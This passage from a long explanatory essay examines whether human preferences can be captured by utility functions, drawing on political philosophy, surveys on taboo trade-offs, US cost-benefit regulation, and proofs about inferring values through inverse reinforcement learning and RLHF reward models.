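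An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Some of this fits the formula. Suppose relief from craving is worth 10 to him and the drug's lasting harm is worth −30. Taking the drug is then worth −20, and losing the craving would be valuable because it would help him stop. But if he takes the drug anyway, the formula doesn't explain why. Raising the value of relief to 40 would make the formula match his behaviour, but it would also imply that he has no conflict.

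Some wishes about one's own desires aren't means to anything. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a man who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes he did. If he wanted this only to keep peace at home, anything else that kept the peace would do just as well, but he would presumably find that suggestion insulting. A utility function can include a term for desiring his wife, but it adds this wish and his current indifference together like any other pair of values, so it can't show that he regards the wish as more truly his own.

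Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the brain's system for deliberate planning might contain a fairly consistent utility function, which habits and simpler systems prevent people from following. The three-year-old's mistake fits this idea, since pointing at what you want usually works. They offer it only as a possibility, though, and it assumes that on reflection people would side with the part of them that plans. But the nurse might calculate carefully that she should take the faraway job, find at the station that she can't get on the train, and be glad for the rest of her life that she stayed.

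## Surveys, political writing and regulation: the positions on the left and the right

If the nurse can't work out how to weigh her parent against her career, a government will find it harder to weigh such things for millions of people. Writers have argued since the French Revolution about whether it should try. Each of the three positions has had well-known supporters on the left, among people who wanted more equal incomes or public ownership, and on the right, among defenders of tradition or free markets. Their support shows that each position is compatible with both left-wing and right-wing politics, but only surveys could show how many people on each side hold it, and the relevant surveys are few and small.

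### Calculation and loyalty

In October 1789, a crowd forced the French royal family to move from Versailles to Paris. The British politician Edmund Burke, whom later conservatives took as a founder, lamented in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that nobody had drawn a sword to defend Marie Antoinette. He wrote that the age of chivalry had given way to one of "sophisters, oeconomists, and calculators". Burke thought people owe their country a loyalty that doesn't depend on what they get in return. He contrasted the state with a partnership in pepper or coffee, which the partners can dissolve whenever it suits them. His view is close to Raz's argument about friendship, since a subject who keeps working out whether loyalty is worthwhile is hardly loyal.

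Liberty Fund's *Burke and the Age of Chivalry* (2024) names Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791) as the most famous reply to Burke. Paine wrote that Burke pitied the plumage but forgot the dying bird, meaning that he grieved for a queen and ignored the people who suffered under the monarchy. The same criticism applies to the moral objection more generally, because someone who refuses to count costs and benefits can easily overlook harm to people they never think about.

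The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle attacked Bentham and his followers. In *Sartor Resartus* (1833–34) he mocked the "Motive-grinder" who tries to produce virtue out of pleasure, and in 1850 he imagined a "Pig Philosophy" in which the universe is an enormous trough. Part of this attack doesn't apply to modern utility functions, because they can rank duty above pleasure. Carlyle's politics also show that someone can despise calculation without respecting people. He first called economics "the dismal science" in an 1849 essay demanding that freed Black people in the West Indies be forced to work.

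On the left, Karl Marx objected to Bentham for a different reason. In a passage from 1846, published in English as *On Bentham and the Principle of Utility* (1936), Marx says that reducing all relationships between people to usefulness seems absurd, but he thinks the reduction has a basis in fact because capitalist society makes those relationships depend on money. He thinks markets changed people first and the theory followed, whereas Radin fears that market language will change people.

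Marx criticized Bentham in a footnote to *Capital* (reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive). To know what is useful for people, he says, one must study human nature as each period of history has modified it, just as one must study the nature of dogs to know what is useful for a dog. He says Bentham simply took the English shopkeeper as the normal human being. This is partly an argument about accuracy. A function fitted to the nurse's choices describes what she wants after a lifetime of needing wages, and she might have wanted other things in another society. It is less clear that Marx thought the description morally wrong, and some scholars read his own ethics as utilitarian.

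Religious writers who belong to neither side have made the moral objection too. The Catholic Church, for example, opposes abortion and criticises unrestrained markets. In the encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993), Pope John Paul II rejected theories that judge an act only by weighing the good and bad it produces, and added that nobody could complete the calculation. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns against valuing people for the work they can do, and bases their worth on a dignity that doesn't depend on ability. Like Anderson's argument, both count only against someone who measures the nurse's worth by her utility or output, and neither addresses whether utility functions can represent preferences.

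### Planning without a common unit

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and socialist, ran an office for economic planning in Bavaria during the revolution of 1919. He thought a socialist economy should calculate in kind, using tonnes of coal, hours of work and numbers of homes instead of money. One of his examples is a choice between burning more coal and making people work harder. The answer depends on whether water power or solar heat will one day replace coal, and on how much we care that people in the future might freeze without it. Neurath thought planners could not reduce all these considerations to a single unit. He wanted experts to draw up several complete plans for the economy and people to choose between them politically.

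Neurath's argument doesn't rule out a utility function. If the people could rank every plan without gaps or circles, we could number the plans by counting, as with the nurse's four jobs. But the numbers would come after the ranking and couldn't help anyone arrive at it. He denies that planners could use a formula to calculate the best plan without asking people to judge between the plans.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used the complexity of people's wants to argue against socialism. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that a central plan would need a complete scale of values that ranks every need of every person, and that nobody has one. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he added that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, who often know only their own circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin begin to use less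 of it without having to know why. Similarly, an official who assigned nurses to hospitals would have to find out about this nurse's parent, sister and promise. If the hospitals advertise their salaries, she can take these into account herself.

Hayek and Neurath therefore agree that no planner could write down a single scale for a whole society, but draw opposite conclusions. Hayek would leave the weighing to individuals who respond to prices. Neurath distrusts prices because people who might freeze in the future can't bid for coal today. Neither writer shows that one person's preferences are too complex for a utility function. Hayek's case for markets even assumes that individuals can weigh their own aims well enough.

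Other Austrian economists are harder to place. Ludwig von Mises told Neurath in 1920 that planners couldn't find the least wasteful way to produce anything without money prices. He and his American follower Murray Rothbard denied that anyone can measure utility or add it up across people, so they rejected much of the utility view. But they also held that every action shows the person ranking what she chose above what she gave up. Rothbard didn't think an action could even reveal indifference, which rules out the gaps in preferences that concern Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Both men accepted a ranking at the moment of choice, which an ordinal function can represent, but insisted that it might change a moment later. Their rejection of cardinal utility doesn't by itself make them supporters of the complexity view.

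### Utility for markets and for equality

The best-known supporters of the utility view on the right taught at the University of Chicago. Becker applied the model of people as maximisers to crime, discrimination and family life, and in 2007 he and Julio Elías argued for paying organ donors. Posner used the same model to explain how people respond to laws, but disagreed with utilitarians about what the law should aim for. In 1979 he proposed that it should maximise wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay.

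Posner illustrated the difference between willingness to pay and utility with a scarce growth hormone. A poor family's child will be a dwarf without it, while a rich family's child will reach normal height anyway but would grow a few inches taller with it. If the rich family will pay more, the hormone is more valuable to them by Posner's measure. He accepted this, partly because officials can observe payments but not utility. Most people would conclude that willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much the hormone matters to each child.

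The Polish socialist Oskar Lange had already proposed a remedy in his essays *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). The state would own the factories, and planners would raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. People would still choose their own jobs and purchases. The state would distribute income so that when two people offered the same price for something, they needed it equally urgently. Lange assumed that people get similar benefits from money, so he thought this required roughly equal incomes. He had also argued in 1934 that if a person can rank changes, such as the step from F to M and the step from M to S, her utility function is cardinal, even without lotteries.

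Abba Lerner, another economist on the left, didn't need to assume that people are alike. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), he argued that if extra money matters less the more a person has, and we can't tell who benefits more from it, equal shares give the highest expected total satisfaction. Suppose the state has £50 to divide between two people. Each person's satisfaction rises with the square root of the money, but one of them, nobody knows which, gets twice as much satisfaction as the other from any sum. If each receives £25, the total is 5 + 10 = 15. If one receives £49 and the other £1, the total is 14 + 1 = 15 when the larger share goes to the person who gets more satisfaction from money and 7 + 2 = 9 when it goes to the other, an average of 12.

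Milton Friedman, a free-market economist, pointed out in a review that Lerner's conclusion depends on our not knowing how much satisfaction each person gets from money. If we discovered a hundred people who got far more satisfaction from money than everyone else, then by Lerner's reasoning we should make them enormously rich. Few egalitarians would agree, so their real reason for wanting equal incomes must be something other than total satisfaction.

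Posner, Lange and Lerner all treated people as maximisers but disagreed about how to combine one person's gains with another's. A person's utility function doesn't determine how to do this, so people with very different politics can accept the utility view.

### Outrage at weighing money against lives

Psychologists have looked for the moral objection among people who have never read Burke or Marx. Fiske and Tetlock observed in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people find it offensive as well as difficult to be asked what their children or friendships are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues set out to measure this reaction and compare it across political groups in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000).

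In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political organisations between 1991 and 1994. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and legal help, and nine that the law forbade or restricted, including human organs, votes and adoption rights for orphans. Outrage averaged 2.68 on a seven-point scale for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Liberals, conservatives and Marxist socialists all reacted strongly to the second group of purchases, while libertarians hardly reacted. When asked how willing they were to campaign against a proposal to sell adoption rights, conservatives averaged 4.97 out of 7, liberals 5.02, socialists 5.39 and libertarians 2.10.

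This fits the political writing, where the sharpest disagreement is within the right, between followers of Burke and followers of Becker. There were also smaller differences between left and right. Socialists took more offence than the other groups at ordinary purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. But Tetlock and colleagues classified only 12 students as libertarians and 14 as socialists, all of them politically active. The groups of liberals and conservatives were larger, at 34 and 30 students, but still small.

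Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90 per cent of people in one of Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in organs and adoption. If the sample was split evenly between left and right, at least 80 per cent of each side opposed these markets, even if all the supporters were on one side. Most people on the left and right would then agree, but only about what people may sell.

Tetlock and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant, because it tested how people react to the weighing. They told 228 people about Robert, a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or use it for equipment and doctors' salaries. Some people read that he decided quickly, and others that he thought for a long time. Average outrage, again out of 7, was as follows:

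| | Decided quickly | Thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Robert does the same thing in both versions of the first row, but people were much angrier with him if he had to think about it. When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, thinking for longer made him look better, and outrage fell from 4.37 to 3.18. So people objected to hesitating between a life and money, as Raz would expect, and not to hard choices or to comparing lives.

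A defender of the utility view can explain the result too. People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally, so Robert's hesitation suggests that he values Johnny's life at not much more than $1 million. Participants may have condemned him for valuing the boy's life too little, rather than for weighing it against money at all. The experiment can't separate these explanations without a director who calculated carefully but concluded that Johnny's life was worth far more than the money.

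The objection also seems to depend on presentation. Tetlock (2003) reports in a later review, *Thinking the unthinkable*, that people often go along with such trade-offs once someone redescribes them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. The story could have mentioned other patients whom Robert's $1 million might have saved. If people would then have forgiven him, their outrage was partly a response to what the story left out. A supporter of the moral objection could answer that clever wording can lead people to accept things they ought to refuse.

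### When money makes a peace deal worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with more at stake than students reading about an imaginary hospital. Their respondents in the West Bank and Gaza were 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The sides are national, so the study can't compare left with right, but it tests whether the same reaction appears among political enemies.

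Everyone in the study opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people could justify giving way on the issue. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers on the issue of land, 54 per cent of the students on Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return, and around 80 per cent of the refugees on the right of return. Each person then read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. For example, these were the versions for one set of settlers.

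| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank, takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With money | the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | the same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |

Adding money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect. It increased both among absolutists, and the same happened with Palestinian students when Israel offered to pay. The symbolic concession instead cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger among the students, even though people didn't think it made the deal more likely to work.

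Giving the land an infinite value wouldn't explain these results. If nothing could make up for losing the land, an extra $1 billion a year should make no difference. If money were a tie-breaker, as it was for the nurse who always put time with her parent first, the offer should help slightly. The absolutists were also open to some trades, since they softened when the other side gave up something sacred of its own.

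The usual reply is that the money changes what is being offered. A settler may see the basic deal as a painful sacrifice for peace and the deal with money as selling his homeland, and a utility function can give the second a lower number. The axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence allow this, since they don't require anyone to prefer more money. Each person also saw only one version of the deal, so the study didn't record how anyone ranked the three.

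But the reply has to cover more than money. In another version for the settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from war and terrorism, and this also made absolutists angrier. Peace isn't a bribe, so the defender has to say that naming any benefit as what Israel gets "in return" turns the concession into a sale. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by describing the same benefit as unconnected to the land. If it's true, a utility function that fits these people has to include their feelings about being asked to trade. It can include them, and anyone who predicted their reaction from the land and the money alone would get its direction wrong.

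Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008) adds interviews with leaders on both sides to the survey evidence. It also contrasts random samples like those in the surveys with the American students who volunteered for Tetlock's experiments. Ginges and colleagues have the better samples, though only of people in one conflict.

### Reagan's order and its critics

Governments have to make such trade-offs. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies, as far as the law allowed, not to regulate unless the expected benefits to society outweighed the costs. To compare cleaner air with the price of filters, an agency had to put a money value on preventing asthma attacks and early deaths.

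Many critics on the left thought cost-benefit analysis was wrong in principle. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981), the political scientist Steven Kelman argued that an act can be right even when its costs exceed its benefits. His example was an old man in Nazi Germany who would lose his pension if he spoke out against Hitler and wouldn't weaken the regime by doing so. Kelman also thought that pricing something people don't normally sell could make them value it less. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his students about a plan to build a ski resort in a wilderness. Many of them would have enjoyed skiing there, but nearly all opposed building it. An official who measured their willingness to pay for lift tickets would have learned only what they wanted as consumers, not what they believed as citizens, which Sen would treat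 as separate rankings.

The left didn't keep to this position. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to keep assessing costs and benefits, but also to consider effects that are hard to put into numbers. McCabe (2026), who worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Barack Obama, defends money values for health in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* as the way to make sure officials take health into account. Without these values, she argues, officials can't clearly compare the benefits to people's lungs with the costs to industry.

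### Weighting benefits by income

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. In 2023, under President Joe Biden, the White House budget office (OMB) revised its instructions to agencies, known as Circular A-4, and allowed them to do otherwise. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function*, sets out the formula, in which each group's gains and losses get the weight

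w = (group's income / median income)^−1.4.

A person on half the median income gets a weight of 0.5^−1.4, or about 2.6. The formula follows if everyone gets the same utility from a given income and an extra dollar matters less as income rises, at a rate set by the exponent. Bernoulli's logarithm would give an exponent of −1, so the same person's dollar would count double. With an exponent of 0, every dollar counts the same, as in the ordinary method. Viscusi calculated the weights for a median household income of $75,000.

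| Household income | Weight on each dollar |
|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 |

Suppose a rule would benefit a person on half the median income by $60 and cost a person on twice the median $100. The rule fails under the ordinary method because its net cost is $40. With the weights, the gain counts as about $158 and the loss as about $38, so the rule passes.

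Think tanks on the left supported distributional weighting. The Economic Policy Institute told OMB that ignoring the declining value of extra income was a clear flaw in existing practice. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that with weights, a dollar's worth of impact represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone, which is Lange's argument about prices applied to regulation.

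Viscusi objects that the weights make regulation an inefficient way to help poor people. If an agency values a $25,000 house at $116,400, it may spend $100,000 to protect it from floods, even though the owner would rather have $70,000 in cash. In the smaller example, the richer person could give the poorer one $80, and both would do better than under the rule. This objection is convincing if somebody will make the payment, but otherwise the poorer person's only alternative to the rule is nothing.

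Viscusi also objects to the utility functions themselves. The formula assumes that people's functions are identical and that society's aim is to add them up, and he sees no compelling reason to think society agrees. OMB also applied its formula inconsistently. It exempted risks to life on the grounds that richer people pay more for safety, which cancels out the lower weight on their dollars. Viscusi replies that the evidence doesn't support a complete offset. For example, suppose a household on twice the median income would pay twice as much for the same safety. With a weight of 0.38 on its dollars, its lives would count for only 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 of a median household's, although OMB wanted every life to count the same.

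Opposition to the weights crossed party lines. Viscusi reports that every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them, though the letter supported reporting who gains and who loses. On the right, Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, criticised the whole draft circular in terms that recall Hayek. She complained in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (2023) that the draft let federal officials override local governments, which know their own circumstances, and individuals, whom it treated as poor judges of their own welfare.

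### American practice in 2026

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump told OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, in an order that the Federal Register published as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February. Dudley told E&E News that revoking it "was the right thing to do".

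A similar circular for government spending, A-94, contained the same weights. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), noted that OMB had not rescinded it. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updated interest rates in an appendix to A-94, but the update is not evidence that any agency still weights benefits by income.

Clinton's order and the 2003 circular still require agencies to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation added its own requirement that it produce a cost-benefit analysis for each rule or give reasons for not doing one (National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026). Some writers want fewer such analyses. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) presents an argument by Greg Leiserson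 and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the required analysis gives little useful guidance on rules about taxes and benefits.

Trump's order also set limits that depend on costs alone. Agencies must identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one they propose, and the total cost of the new rules they completed in the 2025 fiscal year had to be well below zero. In July 2026 the administration published plans to eliminate 702 rules. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reports that liberal groups disputed the projected savings because the analysis didn't fully count the benefits of the rules.

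The EPA went further in January 2026, when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. Viscusi reports that rules on fine particles alone had accounted for half of the monetised benefits of all federal regulations. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that critics called the decision "morally wrong" and that a *New York Times* headline said the EPA had valued human life at zero dollars. The article adds that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health, perhaps because Congress understood that people recoil from pricing lives.

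The EPA said that the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence justified, and that it would keep estimating pollution reductions while it looked for better methods. It didn't say that pricing lives was wrong. This is a complexity argument, and uncertainty about the figures is a fair reason to publish a range. But when costs appear in dollars and benefits only in tonnes, officials may treat the benefits as worth nothing. Neurath wanted to do without a common unit for both costs and benefits. Kelman objected to putting a dollar value on a life in 1981, but by 2026 many people on his side of politics objected when the EPA stopped doing so.

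## Proofs about learning: what choices can reveal about values

Officials who use workers' wages to put a money value on a life infer people's values from their choices. Value learning applies the same idea to AI. The machine infers what people value from their choices, judgements or words, so the designer doesn't have to write down a utility function with a thousand terms. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about how well this can work. Most assume that a person has a utility function and concern whether anyone could find it.

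### From behaviour to rewards

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's behaviour to rewards that would explain it. A reward function is much like a utility function for someone who acts repeatedly. It gives a number to each action in each situation, and the person tries to make the total as large as possible, usually giving later rewards less weight.

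*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring rewards from behavior. An engineer may only want a machine to copy an expert. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions self-driving vehicles that use rewards inferred from expert demonstrations to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. If the car drives well, it doesn't matter whether the inferred rewards are what the experts cared about. But someone who wants to know what a person values needs the inferred rewards to be right.

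Either way, the method needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest is that people always do what is best by their own lights. A more forgiving assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they usually do:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the option).

Suppose the nurse gives the job near her parent (S) a utility of 1 and the better-paid job far away (M) a utility of 0.6. If β is 0, she chooses at random. She chooses S about 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 98 per cent of the time if β is 10.

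Even when a person makes no mistakes, several reward functions fit her behaviour. Some differ only in scale, which is harmless. Differences in what she values are more of a problem. The nurse, for example, may be staying for her parent or for the town. An observer could find out which by seeing what she does if her parent moves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if an observer sees someone act in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred rewards will also work in new environments, even if they don't exactly match that person's actual rewards.

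### Values or mistakes

Because people make mistakes, watching them in more environments isn't enough to determine what they value. The nurse who stays might value her parent and be choosing well, or she might value the pay and be choosing badly.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. More data wouldn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the nurse would do and say in every situation. If she says that she loves her parent, the observer can still attribute this to a planner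 that makes her say it by mistake.

Scientists often have many explanations for the same data and prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. These three explanations are all very short:

| Rewards | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | does what the nurse does, whatever the rewards |
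| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | takes the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | takes the lowest immediate reward |

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Any correct explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so it must contain about as much information as the description and cannot be much shorter. But the observer learns nothing useful about her values from these explanations.

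An explanation that people would accept probably has to be longer, because it must describe the nurse's biases in detail. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the nurse would have to include how strong such effects are for her, and in which situations. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from errors.

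Their result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. One explanation of the nurse's behaviour is that she values her parent's company and does what is best by her values. Another is that she hates her parent's company and does what is worst by her values. Both produce the same behaviour, and the program for the second needs only two extra minus signs. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants something or its opposite, and a machine that guessed wrong would work against everything she cares about.

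One weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation of the nurse takes a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of inferring values. If a cook puts sugar in the soup instead of salt, everyone in the kitchen thinks it was a mistake. People make such judgements all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions", and a machine would also need them to infer values.

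The result is a problem for the view that choices alone show what a person values. It isn't evidence that the person has no utility function, since the proof assumes she has one. It doesn't favour the complexity view either, because someone who described the nurse with a set of utility functions, or with a list of her reasons, would also have to decide which of her actions were mistakes.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

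Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper finds that if a machine assumes people choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead it to wrong conclusions about their values. If it instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will correctly infer which behaviour is best for a person as long as she is always more likely to take the best action than any other. It doesn't need to know how often she makes mistakes.

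That condition fails for the three-year-olds who point at the tray with five treats and so receive two. They often make the wrong choice, and an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that random noise can't account for systematic errors. Researchers can add known biases to their models one at a time, but any bias they miss will distort the values they infer.

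The observer also has to know the rate at which a person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that the standard methods can't guarantee exactly the right rewards if this rate is wrong, but they supposed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the methods can't guarantee even nearly correct rewards, however small the error in the rate.

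Suppose, for example, that an observer assumes the nurse values a reward next year at 90 per cent of the same reward now, and finds rewards that fit her behaviour. He could add a penalty of 900 for starting a training course and a bonus of 1,000 when it ends a year later. Under his assumption these cancel, since −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the new rewards fit her behaviour equally well. So would a penalty of 900,000 and a bonus of 1,000,000. But if she actually values next year's rewards at 91 per cent, these larger figures make the course worth 10,000 to her, which could outweigh everything else in her life. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than one percentage point.

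The same paper proves a similar result for small errors about how the world works, such as the chance that a job application succeeds. It also shows that large differences in values can produce only small differences in behaviour. A nurse who chooses S 50.1 per cent of the time and one who chooses M 50.1 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but they behave so similarly that no realistic number of observations would distinguish them.

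These are worst cases. Nobody would seriously propose that the nurse values finishing a course at a million, and Skalse and Abate note that a designer could avoid some of the problem by ruling out such reward functions in advance. But the designer would have to be sure not to rule out the true one. The theorems show that the method has no guarantee, which matters most when a powerful system will act on the result, but they don't show how large the errors usually are.

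More recent papers add to what an observer has to know. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an AI agent's behaviour leaves open what it believes about the world as well as what it is trying to achieve. Two agents can act alike in familiar conditions and differently once conditions change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. If the nurse tried the city for a month and came back, such a method might count the month as evidence that she likes the city, even though she was finding out that she doesn't. The paper studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning, without assuming that her choices are close to the best.

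Asking people questions has similar problems to watching their choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. A program used earlier answers to pick the next question that would be most informative. When a simulated person followed a few yes-or-no rules but the program modelled her as adding up weighted features, its predictions stayed inaccurate however well it chose the questions. When a person changed her mind completely and there were many features to consider, choosing questions carefully worked no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes worse, because the program relied on outdated answers. Choosing them carefully did help when the changes and the noise were small. Since the people were simulated, the study can't show which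 case is most like real moral judgement.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection, directed partly at "assistance games", in which an AI system treats a person's utility function as unknown and tries to learn it while helping her. It argues that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it adds that if values are incommensurable, the function the system is trying to learn doesn't exist.

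The nurse with a gap in her preferences has two utility functions. One gives S and M the values 0.7 and 0.42, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.6. A system that gave each function an equal chance of being her true one would average them, get 0.6 for S and 0.51 for M, and advise her to stay. It would treat that advice as something further questions would confirm or correct. But if both functions together describe her, she has no preference between S and M for the system to discover, and its advice would settle a question that she hasn't settled. This objection is as strong as the evidence for gaps. Laboratory experiments found that gaps are real but infrequent in choices between gambles.

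### Turning comparisons into scores

Companies that train chatbots mostly ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, rather than observing how people live. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores the chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

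P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. The chance of choosing each option depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

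The model can't represent a cycle. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time. Then A must score 1 more than B and 2 more than C, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If they actually prefer C to A 73 per cent of the time, no scores will fit. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, so the scores alone would wrongly suggest that people have no preference among the answers.

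The gaps measure how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how much the choice matters to them. Nearly everyone would take £10 over £9, so those options would get very different scores. The nurse may be almost evenly split between S and M, so the two would get almost the same score, even though this is the most important decision of her life.

### Disagreement that the scores hide

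In practice, the comparisons come from many people, but the Bradley–Terry model treats them as though they all came from one person with one set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, investigate the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made them.

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a woman who asks whether to move away from an ailing parent. Answer A advises her to stay, B sets out both sides, and C advises her to go. Of the people who compare the answers, 60 per cent rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. They compare two answers at a time, and each pair comes up equally often.

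| Comparison | Actual result | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% prefer A | 42% prefer A |
| A against C | 60% prefer A | 78% prefer A |
| B against C | 100% prefer B | 82% prefer B |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most actually prefer A, and the chatbot will learn to give answer B.

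Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores always rank the options by their average success against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Here A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent, so B comes first. If nobody had compared C with anything, A would have come first, so the order of A and B depends on an option that nobody ranks first. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons, and the majority's favourite, A, would come first.

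B may still be the right answer, depending on how much people care, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose it makes sense to add up different people's utilities, and consider two possibilities for the majority.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's utilities in both cases | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Majority's utilities, first case | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average over everyone, first case | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
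| Majority's utilities, second case | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average over everyone, second case | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

In the first case, the majority like B almost as much as A, so B gives the highest total. In the second, they like B hardly more than C, so A gives the highest total. But each person ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so their comparisons are also the same. No method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons it has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit, and warn designers not to treat learned scores as expected utilities.

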